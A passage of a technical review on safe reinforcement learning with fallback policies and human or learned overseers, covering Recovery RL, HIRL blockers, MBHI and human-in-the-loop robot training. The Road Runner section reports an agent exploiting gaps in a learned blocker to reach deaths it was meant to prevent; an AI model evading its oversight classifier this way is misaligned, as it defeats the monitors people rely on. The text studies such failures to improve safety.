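Here c is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ_risk makes later violations count less. If the risk of the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

Because of this discounting, the critic gives little weight to distant collisions. In one simulated task, γ_risk was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. If the agent is certain to collide in six steps, the risk is 0.8⁶ = 0.26, so the task policy keeps control. The recovery policy takes over only when the collision is five steps away, which may be too late for a robot that needs longer to stop. With a higher γ_risk, the recovery policy takes over sooner, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

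After a handover, the algorithm records the task policy's proposed action together with the result of the recovery action. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task, because the task policy couldn't learn what its proposed actions led to.

The safety critic and the recovery policy need training before the task policy starts to explore, so the researchers caused violations on purpose. In the navigation tasks, for example, they steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle.

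| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 8,000 | 455 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 |
| Real robot arm avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that such violations are more controlled than those of an exploring agent. That is true of a robot arm gently touching a plastic obstacle, but nobody could collect examples of a delivery robot hitting pedestrians this way. The block-lifting agent still did well with only 1,000 recorded steps, but did much worse with no training on recorded data. Yang and colleagues add that the method depends heavily on how many different situations the data covers.

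On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best of five earlier methods. On the real robot arm, it achieved 3 times as many, based on three training runs. These results show a better trade-off between success and harm, but not that the harm was small, because an agent with many successes can score well despite many violations. The ratio also leaves out violations in the recorded data.

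### When the fallback is not safe

A handover prevents harm only if the fallback can handle the situation at that point. In the example with a budget of 10, suppose the program estimates that the fallback will add a cost of 3, but it actually adds 8. The learner's action passes the test, but the episode ends with a total cost of 14.

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control when violations occurred. The recovery policy was in control for about 83% to 86% of violations in the maze, depending on the version, and for at least 95% in the block-lifting task. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avoid it. On the real robot arm, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had not detected the danger.

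An unreliable fallback can even make training more dangerous. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots with a fallback that takes over when the robot's height or tilt leaves a set range. They compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm that had no fallback, and with an adaptation of Recovery RL that kept its relabelling rule but used the same fixed fallback. The table shows the number of falls during training, averaged over ten runs.

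| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 robot dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Adapted Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

In tests, the fallback restored the robot's balance 97% to 100% of the time on HalfCheetah and Go1, but only 70% to 91% of the time on Ant. With adapted Recovery RL, Ant fell more often than with no fallback. Daneshmand and colleagues explain that the learner kept returning to states where the fallback often failed and never learned to avoid them itself.

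SafeExplorer leaves the fallback's actions out of the learner's ordinary policy update. It separately trains the learner to imitate them, but only when the recovery succeeded. This condition made the biggest difference on Ant. But a fallback isn't always necessary. On HalfCheetah, two constrained learning methods averaged only 17 and 9 falls without a fallback.

The table leaves out falls that happened while the researchers trained the fallback itself. Compared with no fallback, SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 when those falls are not counted, but only by factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 when they are. A fallback trained in a simulator may also fail on a real robot. On a fourth simulated robot, using an especially poor fallback led to about three times as many falls as using none. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a fallback succeeds before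 using it in training.

### When the fallback is too cautious

In SOOPER, a fallback with a very low cost gives the learner more freedom. If the learner has 4 units of budget left, a fallback that needs only 1 of them leaves more room than one that needs 3. Learning slows down when the fallback is safe but gives the learner little help with its task.

Wendl and colleagues tested this in a navigation task by halving the radius of the goal, which made it harder to find. One agent started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but its fallback was simple braking, and it used SAILR's rule to decide when to hand over control. It stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the trained policy as both starting point and fallback. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes, even when they had the trained policy as a fallback. A good starting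 policy therefore sped up learning more than a good fallback alone did. In another navigation task, SOOPER reached equally good final performance with three fallbacks that differed in caution.

A fallback policy can also take over too often. According to *RECREG* (2026), a later method that also trains a task policy and a backup policy, Recovery RL may intervene unnecessarily. Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of continuing with the current mix of task and recovery policies, but the safest possible policy might handle the same situation easily. If the fallback takes over at every busy crossing, the learner gets no practice there, even when crossing would have been safe.

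A cautious policy that works in every situation may be too hard to write or learn. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the safety critic could then call a human supervisor to take over.

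## A person who blocks dangerous actions, and a classifier that takes over

People can often recognise a dangerous action even when they can't write a rule, a model or a fallback policy that would prevent it. Saunders and colleagues use this ability in human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). A person watches the agent from the start of training and blocks every catastrophic action. Nobody can keep this up for the 100 million steps that training may take, so a classifier called the blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions and then takes over.

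### From a person's decisions to a blocker

The person controls the connection between the agent and the environment. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the person sees it together with the current state.
2. The person lets an acceptable action through. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
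3. The program stores the state, the proposed action and a label that records whether the person blocked it.

The researchers then train the blocker on these labels and test it on labelled examples kept out of the training data. Once it does well on the test, the blocker replaces the person and checks every action. It has to stay permanently, because the agent may still propose catastrophic actions, either at random or because it has forgotten the penalty, as happened in Pong.

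A person can block dangerous actions without first defining what counts as a catastrophe. For example, an operator can stop the delivery robot at the edge of a frozen pond even if they never thought to write a rule about frozen ponds.

HIRL builds on the work of Abel and colleagues, whose program stored each pair of state and action that a person had blocked, and blocked that pair whenever it came up again. The person could stop watching once the program had stored every catastrophic pair. On a street, the list would never be complete, because a pedestrian can stand in endlessly many positions. Abel and colleagues noted that the program would then have to generalise from the stored cases to new ones, which HIRL's blocker is meant to do.

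### Setting the threshold

The blocker in HIRL is a neural network that takes an image of the game and the proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The program blocks every action with a score above a chosen threshold. Suppose three dangerous actions score 0.90, 0.35 and 0.08, and three harmless ones score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.5 blocks no harmless actions but misses two dangerous ones. A threshold of 0.05 blocks all three dangerous actions but also two harmless ones.

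Blocking a harmless action only slows the agent down, whereas missing a dangerous one results in a catastrophe. But if the blocker stops too many harmless actions, the agent can't learn its task at all. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a very low threshold for blocking and raising it gradually until the agent can learn.

A blocker that catches every dangerous action in a test can still miss some during training. If it misses 2.5% of dangerous actions, it has a 5% chance of catching all of them in a test with 120 examples (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that attempts 10,000 dangerous actions during training would get about 250 of them past the blocker.

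### Results in three Atari games

The researchers chose one outcome in each Atari game to count as a catastrophe, since nothing in the games is truly catastrophic. In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird that collects seed while a coyote chases it.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the blocker did instead | Result with HIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No catastrophes |
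| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Kept the agent's movement but removed the shot | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Two of the researchers oversaw each new agent for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

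In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, but there were still about 100 deaths per million frames. Blocking didn't appear to slow learning in any of the games. The protected agents improved faster than agents that only received penalties and earned much more reward.

In Pong, the researchers also tested whether the blocker could protect agents it had not been trained on. These included agents with different networks, one with a different learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. This is encouraging, but the Pong blocker only had to recognise how low the paddle was. All three games also suited HIRL because the catastrophes occurred from the start of play. If a danger appears only on a later level, the person has to keep watching until the agent gets there.

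### How an agent found a gap in the blocker

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker failed badly. Agents in this game are known to learn to die at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than they can on the unfamiliar second level. The blocker should have prevented this by stopping every death on the first level.

For most of training the blocker seemed to work, apart from a few brief rises in the death rate. After 16 million frames, the rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from other positions, and the blocker presumably didn't recognise the danger.

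Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The agent was penalised for deaths that the blocker recognised and earned points for deaths that it missed, so ordinary learning led the agent towards the second kind without it needing to know that a blocker existed.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, so the careful labelling was well worth the time. But the researchers only knew to look for mistakes because the agent had already died many times. With a real robot, they would have learned of these mistakes through accidents.

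The failure is also an example of distribution shift, where the situations a system meets change and earlier data can become unreliable. The person labels a beginner's actions, but the blocker later has to judge an experienced agent that goes to new places and behaves differently. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. The person would have to return before the agent finds a dangerous action that the blocker misses, and in Road Runner the blocker had performed well for millions of frames before the agent found one.

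### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

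ρ was this low only because the agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone early in training. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, then even for a danger this simple, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours.

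A blocker therefore takes more of the person's time to train when the agent is safer, because the person has to wait longer for each dangerous action. This is a problem for a robot that starts out imitating a careful driver, as many real robots would. It rarely attempts anything dangerous, but it still needs a blocker for when it does. Agents that learn faster can have the same problem, since they soon stop providing examples of dangerous actions.

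The penalties can also increase the time the person has to spend. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it wasn't penalised, and for many episodes it never went near the other two. The researchers estimated that the person would have needed 70 hours to collect examples for all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

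That solution requires knowing where the dangers are and being able to put the agent there. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee those frames, and conclude that HIRL in this form would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied environments.

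In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues deliberately kept ρ low. While a person was labelling, the researchers hid the penalty for catastrophes from the agent so that it wouldn't learn to avoid them, and they started some episodes close to an obstacle. The person only had to say whether the agent had reached the obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per label. Oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. They did all of this in simulation. On a real street, the same method would mean repeatedly placing an untrained robot next to pedestrians and relying on the operator to catch every mistake. Xu and colleagues also suggest using existing records that contain catastrophes, which would avoid staging new ones.

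### Training a blocker on fewer labels

The agent used during labelling also affects how much the blocker learns from each label. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) compared labels of a model-free agent's actions with labels of a model-based agent's actions. The agents had to cross a small island, drawn as a grid, without stepping into the water. The table shows how well each blocker did on separate test data.

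| Labelled steps | Dangers caught, model-based | Dangers caught, model-free | Blocks that were necessary, model-based | Blocks that were necessary, model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 69% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 81% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Both blockers caught most dangers even with few labels, but the model-free one did so partly by blocking almost indiscriminately. With 500 or 750 labels, nearly half its blocks were unnecessary. Prakash and colleagues think the model-based agent produced better labels because it explored more randomly and so showed the blocker a wider range of situations.

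They then counted catastrophes over 1,200 training episodes with blockers trained on 1,000 labelled steps. The hybrid agent in the next table started with model-based planning, then switched to model-free learning that began from its successful attempts.

| Agent | Catastrophes in a 4 × 4 grid with fire | Catastrophes on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with blocker | 54 | 157 |
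| Hybrid, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

On the island, the hybrid agent without a blocker had fewer catastrophes than the model-free agent with one. Learning more efficiently can therefore prevent more harm than adding a mediocre blocker, because the agent attempts fewer dangerous actions.

The 22 catastrophes in the last row also show that a perfect test result doesn't guarantee safety. The model-based blocker had caught 100% of the dangers in its test data after 1,000 labelled steps, yet the agent still ended up in the water. The test data evidently didn't include all the situations that the agent met later. This gap appeared even in a world of a few dozen squares when the blocker had to work from images.

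### When blocking comes too late

An operator who takes 0.8 seconds to judge each observation could just keep up with a delivery robot that makes one decision a second. The race car in the SOOPER experiments made 60 decisions a second, so it would have to run 48 times slower for the operator to judge each one. Games and computer tasks can run more slowly, although learning may then take too long, but a car can't be slowed down in the middle of a bend.

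Some catastrophes can't be averted at the last moment, however fast the overseer reacts. Saunders and colleagues give the example of losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle. Handwritten rules that look only one step ahead have the same problem. Saunders and colleagues avoided such cases in their experiments, so their overseers only had to recognise immediate danger and needed no skill at the game.

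Xu and colleagues address it with MBHI, a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate what the agent would do over the next several steps. The blocker scores the danger of each simulated step. If the threshold is 0.5 and the predicted danger over the next three steps is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.6, the blocker intervenes now, even though the next step is harmless. A planner then uses the same model to search for a safe sequence of actions and carries out the first action. MBHI uses four copies of the blocker and four of the model, each trained slightly differently, so that the prediction depends less on the errors of any single network.

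The clearest test involved a puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. Xu and colleagues used one puck that could stop immediately and another that needed 13 steps to stop from full speed. They compared MBHI with a version of HIRL that used the same blocker and planner but didn't look ahead. MBHI had close to zero catastrophes with both pucks, while HIRL worked well only with the one that could stop immediately. HIRL also failed to protect a robot arm and a four-legged robot effectively, although it still had far fewer catastrophes than the same learning algorithm with no blocker.

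Engineers still have to choose how many steps ahead the program looks. It must look far enough ahead for the agent to get out of danger, but looking further made little difference to safety and increased the computing time. MBHI also starts by taking random actions to collect training data for its model. The look-ahead can't protect the agent during that period, so somebody else has to. Unlike a shield computed from a correct model, the look-ahead comes with no guarantee, because the networks that predict the future and judge the danger can be wrong.

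### Larger models in the overseer's place

Since 2025, researchers have automated more of the human overseer's work, sometimes with networks pretrained on large collections of images and text. Most of these systems reduce the amount of help a robot needs, but few are designed to stop every catastrophic action, which was the purpose of HIRL.

The system closest to a blocker comes from *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on a robot arm. Like Recovery RL, it hands control to a recovery policy and learns from failures that people cause on purpose, but it judges risk by predicting the arm's next few steps. An operator spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the arm into failures, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall, and recording successful attempts and recoveries. Staging failures removes the long wait that makes ρ so time-consuming. Over 50 training episodes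 per task, the system reduced failures by 73.1% on average, compared with the same learning method without protection.

A network can also learn to predict when a person would step in, and the agent can use the prediction to avoid those situations. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, did this with a 16-joint robot hand. Their operator took control only when the hand was about to drop an object or leave the workspace. A network learned to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step, and training steered the policy away from situations where that probability was high. Because the operator usually acts before anything breaks, the agent can learn to avoid damage without first causing it. On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% without the predictor.

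Yin and colleagues kept the prediction out of the agent's value estimates because it describes an operator's habits, not how bad an outcome actually is. Their results come from one operator and one training run per task, so another person's habits might lead to a different policy. Like a penalty, the prediction doesn't block dangerous actions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a similar imitation of the person's decisions to let a robot request help. Its method improved takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40% compared with one that requests help when the robot is uncertain.

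A pretrained model that could already recognise danger might remove the need for labelling. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three general-purpose models that take in both images and text. Without special training for the task, each model classified 34,912 labelled frames from robots moving through offices and crowds as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best configuration classified 73% of frames correctly. However, none of the 96 configurations recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, so a blocker that relied on the "unsafe" label would miss about 99% of them.

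A monitor could also react to the label "potentially unsafe", and Farooq and colleagues conclude that the models can support early warning. However, InternVL, which gave the best early warnings in several configurations, also had the least reliable confidence scores. When it worked from camera images alone, its scores tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so engineers can't fix the problem by moving a threshold.

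Other systems let a model override the agent to speed up learning. *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems* (2025) has a language model temporarily replace the actions of several agents that are learning together. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most human interventions in robot training deal with attempts that are safe but making no progress. Their system, built on a pretrained vision-language model, estimates how much progress the robot is making. When progress stalls for several steps, it steers the robot back towards a promising situation from an earlier attempt. On five tasks with a real robot arm, this reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But lack of progress is a poor sign of danger, because a delivery robot can make good progress along its route while speeding towards a pedestrian.

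*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced human control much further. The system learns during training when to let the robot's own policy act, when to guide the robot back to a demonstrated path, and when to run a program of ready-made movements. A person controlled only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% under a standard method that relies on an operator for corrections. The robot needed no less help overall, with automatic or human assistance controlling 56% of steps, but almost all of it was automatic. The remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states, but the person still had to be ready to take over at any time.

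## Human takeovers while a robot trains

The overseer in HIRL only blocked dangerous actions. In much current robot training, an operator also steers the robot out of trouble, and the robot learns from these corrections. Many of these systems build on HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to teach robot arms tasks such as plugging parts into a computer motherboard and fitting a timing belt.

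Operators take over to prevent breakage when the robot is heading for a state it can't recover from. They also take over when it is stuck in a habit that would take a long time to unlearn, which shortens training but doesn't make it safer. Most experiments with takeovers measure success and human effort, but few count damage or near misses.

### One takeover, step by step

Before training, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations and some examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on these examples gives the robot a reward when the task is complete and nothing otherwise. For example, the robot might have to push a memory card into its slot, with each attempt lasting 40 steps.

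1. The policy moves the card towards the slot. At step 21 it starts to push too hard on one side, and the card tilts in the gripper.
2. At step 24 the operator moves a 3D mouse, whose commands replace the policy's actions. The operator lifts the card and straightens it.
3. The operator lets go after step 30. The policy resumes and inserts the card at step 40, which earns a reward of 1.
4. The program stores steps 24 to 30 twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. It stores all other steps, including the bad push, only with the robot's own experience.
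5. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from each collection and updates its value estimates.
6. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates and sends the new policy to the robot.

Storing the corrections twice gives them extra weight. If the demonstration collection holds 2,500 steps and the robot's own collection holds 20,000, the algorithm draws each corrected step nine times as often as a step the robot took on its own.

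For tasks that involve contact, a controller beneath the policy adds to the operator's protection. It limits the commands that reach the arm and lets the arm yield when it touches something. Luo, Xu and colleagues write that this controller must be safe enough for the robot to explore with random actions.

The robots succeeded in every test attempt after one to two and a half hours of training on most tasks and six hours on the timing belt. The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same approach succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card and in none of the attempts to assemble a car dashboard. When a robot had to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers relied on demonstrations instead of takeovers because live corrections would have been impractical.

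### Learning from the correction or from its timing

A correction shows the robot how to recover from a mistake but gives it little incentive to avoid one. In the example, the bad push at step 21 came 19 steps before a success. With a discount factor of 0.97, passing the reward back along the attempt gives that push a value of 0.97¹⁹, or 0.56. A clean attempt that finished ten steps sooner would have given step 21 a value of 0.76. The robot can therefore learn that tilting the card wastes time, but not that it might have broken the slot. If the operator prevents a breakage and loses only two steps, the value falls by only 6%.

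*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the misplaced credit given to actions that lead up to a takeover. A network trained on demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed, and the method uses it to find the stretch before the takeover where progress fell. It then compares the estimated values of the operator's action and the policy's action at the moment of takeover. If the policy's action is valued at 0.7 and the operator's at 0.5, the method lowers the learning targets in that stretch by up to 0.2, with the largest reductions at the end. It also trains the policy directly to prefer the operator's action. On five robot tasks, the average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control was 32.3%, compared with 47.1%.

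In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the robot instead learns from the moment of takeover. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, rather than to avoid such situations. RLIF gives the last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other action 0. The robot then learns to avoid takeovers, and the operator only has to notice mistakes, not correct them well. As with Yin and colleagues' takeover predictor, the robot can learn to avoid an accident without having had one.

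In a simulated hopping task, a deliberately poor expert scored about 15 on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's score. The RLIF agent that learned from this expert's takeovers scored 108, while an agent that imitated the corrections scored 25. But an agent that only tries to avoid takeovers may neglect its task. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that RLIF with its original rewards at first learned to open a cabinet but got worse after about 3,000 training steps, which they attribute to the lack of a reward for success.

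*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) combines both signals. It keeps an imitation policy unchanged and trains a second network to adjust the policy's actions. This second network imitates the operator's corrections directly and also receives small penalties for the last three steps before a takeover. The table compares the rewards for an attempt that includes one takeover.

| Recorded step | HIL-SERL | RLIF | Res-HIL |
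|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps before the takeover | 0 | 0 | −0.018 |
| Two steps before | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Last step before | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Steps under human control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful final step | 1 | 0 | 10 |

On an easy task, putting a peg into a hole, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator had to intervene throughout. Without direct imitation of the corrections, it reached only 20%. In this task, what the operator did to correct the robot mattered more for learning than when they stepped in, but the penalties reduced how often they had to intervene.

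### Late and inconsistent takeovers

A penalty at the moment of takeover assumes that the operator reacts promptly and consistently. To test this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. Even when the same operator judged the same failure, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second to travel almost 7 metres. The operators may have been less alert watching videos than they would be controlling a real robot.

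Late takeovers are dangerous, and the robot also learns the wrong thing from them. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and the operator reacts half a second late, RLIF penalises an action taken about five steps after the mistake. That action may have been a sensible attempt to recover. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested the extreme case, a simulated operator who stepped in at random. In a task where a robot hand had to rotate a pen, the average score fell from 78 to 35.

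Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against long takeovers that repeatedly steer the robot all the way to success, especially early in training, because they inflate the value estimates. The robot may then overrate situations from which only the operator could have succeeded.

GAINS estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. Suppose a fast push has four equally likely outcomes worth −1, −1, 9 and 9, with the low values due to takeovers, and a slow push has outcomes worth 3, 3, 4 and 4. The fast push has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. GAINS samples several actions from the policy and compares only the lower part of each range. If it uses the lower half, the fast push scores −1 and the slow push 3, so the robot pushes slowly.

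Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also counted safety violations in simulation, including when the robot left the workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. In a task with three boxes to arrange, GAINS reached 94% success, compared with 50% for RLIF and 27% for HIL-SERL. When the researchers removed the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and total violations during training rose by 28 on average. A low violation count can also mean that a robot has learned to do very little. Changing how the network learns from large errors reduced violations but cut success by 30.7%, because the robot became too cautious to make progress.

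These simulations used real people's timing, but a trained policy made the corrections, which were therefore more reliable than a person's would be. On two real-robot tasks, GAINS exceeded 90% success within an hour. The researchers didn't allow safety violations on the real robots, so those trials can't measure how many violations GAINS would have prevented.

Operators correct a robot more consistently in some directions than in others. Someone plugging in a charger might always shift it 2 millimetres to the left but lift it by a different amount each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the usual correction and how much it varies in each direction. The learned policy must stay close to the prediction in directions where corrections are consistent and has more freedom in the others. On three real tasks, this needed less human control than a method that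 treats all directions alike. In one task, hanging up a snack packet, the share of steps under human control fell from 62.1% to 17.0%, while success rose from 21.7% to 85%.

### What operators step in for

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed when HIL-SERL needs a person, taking tasks where the robot brings a held object to a single target. They found four kinds of trouble:

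- The policy settles into a bad habit, and the arm hovers around one spot with smaller and smaller movements.
- Wrong value estimates keep driving the robot away from the target.
- The robot explores normally, but an obstacle is in the way, so it may collide or get stuck.
- The robot jams against the target object and makes no further progress.

Much of the operator's work is getting a stalled robot moving again, and AutoSERL automates this with one recorded demonstration. The program compares the arm's position with a section of the recorded path, and over time it moves that section forward along the path. If the arm is more than 2 centimetres away and the nearest point lies ahead, the program moves the arm to within 5 millimetres of the path. If the arm makes almost no progress near the target for 20 steps, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

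AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 attempts at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. Hanging up a roll of correction tape, for example, took 25 minutes of training with AutoSERL and 60 with HIL-SERL. The guidance also keeps the robot away from fixed obstacles, because the operator avoided them in the demonstration. It does not keep the robot away from a hand that reaches into the workspace later.

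Two further tests show that automatic help can hurt performance. The robot did worse with guidance but no recovery from jams than with neither, because the guidance could lead it into places where it was likely to jam. In a drawer-opening task, success peaked and then declined when the guidance never ended. AutoSERL therefore switches off all help after the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. This makes sense for learning, but it also removes a safeguard while the policy is still changing.

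### Choosing between the learner and automatic help

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues compared UniIntervene++ with its predecessor, UniIntervene, and with HIL-SERL and AutoSERL. The table shows averages over five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
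| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene++ succeeded only 18 more times than HIL-SERL in 300 test attempts, but it needed much less human control. In an hour of training, a person steered the robot for about 28 seconds instead of 32 minutes, although someone still had to watch.

UniIntervene++ uses a separate network to choose between the learner, the demonstrated path and the coded routine of ready-made movements. The network estimates the value of each from the camera images and the results of recent choices. It learns these values from the task reward, minus penalties for using help and taking a long time. If it estimates 5 for the learner, 6 for the path and 7 for the routine, it normally picks the routine. If the cameras can't locate the object and the routine has no workable plan, it picks the path instead. The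 chosen controller runs for several steps before the program decides again. The operator can override all three controllers, but human takeover isn't one of the network's choices.

Early in training, the routine often works when the learner fails. If the program kept choosing the routine, the learner would get little practice, and the program would have no evidence that the learner had improved. A robust shield that never permits an untried action has the same problem. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly lets the learner act for a period without automatic help. The learner passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, while straying or a safety stop shortens it.

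In a task where the robot had to move a ring, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its unaided success rate rose from zero to 88%. Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without the periods when the learner acts without automatic help, so it is unknown how much those periods contributed. They also carry some risk because the learner is inexperienced, although they end early if a human takes over or the robot strays far from the path.

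Without the coded routine, success fell to zero on both tasks that Lin and colleagues used for this test. Without the movement back to the path, success was about 50%. Code prepared for the task had thus replaced much of the operator's steering, and such code is another form of prior knowledge.

### Why fewer takeovers do not mean less harm

The share of training steps under human control measures how much the operator worked, not how much harm they prevented. An operator who missed every danger would have a takeover rate of zero. One who controlled 0.77% of 50,000 steps (385 steps) could have prevented several breakages or only corrected a few bad grips.

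Iavorskaia and colleagues instruct operators to take over when failure, damage or an unrecoverable departure from the task is likely, and to return control once the robot can recover. The published takeover rate combines takeovers that prevented damage with those that saved time. Researchers could separate the two if operators also recorded the reason for each takeover.

Success rates can also hide harm. In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first. After training with HIL-SERL, the robot sometimes pushed the lid straight through instead, which could damage the parts. Its success rate in testing was 84%, but would have been 100% if the researchers had counted those attempts as successes.

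Luo, Xu and colleagues offer some direct evidence that a robot can train without damaging delicate parts. After their robot had assembled the motherboard, the computer started, which they take as a sign that training had not harmed the components. This is encouraging, but it comes from one machine on a workbench, with a controller that limited the arm's commands. Most of these experiments show that people can teach a robot with less and less steering, but their success and takeover rates don't measure how often the robot caused harm before the operator reacted.

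### Takeovers on streets and in corridors

A mobile robot can hurt people as well as break things. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes training a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive down a corridor with obstacles and people, some of whom walked straight into its path. The robot started with no demonstrations and received no reward. When the operator took over, the algorithm learned from both the operator's action, which it assigned a target value of 1, and the action the robot had proposed, which it assigned −1.

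Training took 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. In tests afterwards, the robot passed static obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%, and it made every emergency stop. A policy that only imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 50%, 45% and 60% of trials on the same three tests. Each test had 20 trials, so the robot failed twice with moving people. A failure could mean a collision or getting stuck. Peng and colleagues don't report how many collisions occurred while the real robot was learning.

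*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) compares methods in the MetaDrive driving simulator and reports their safety cost during training separately from that in later tests.

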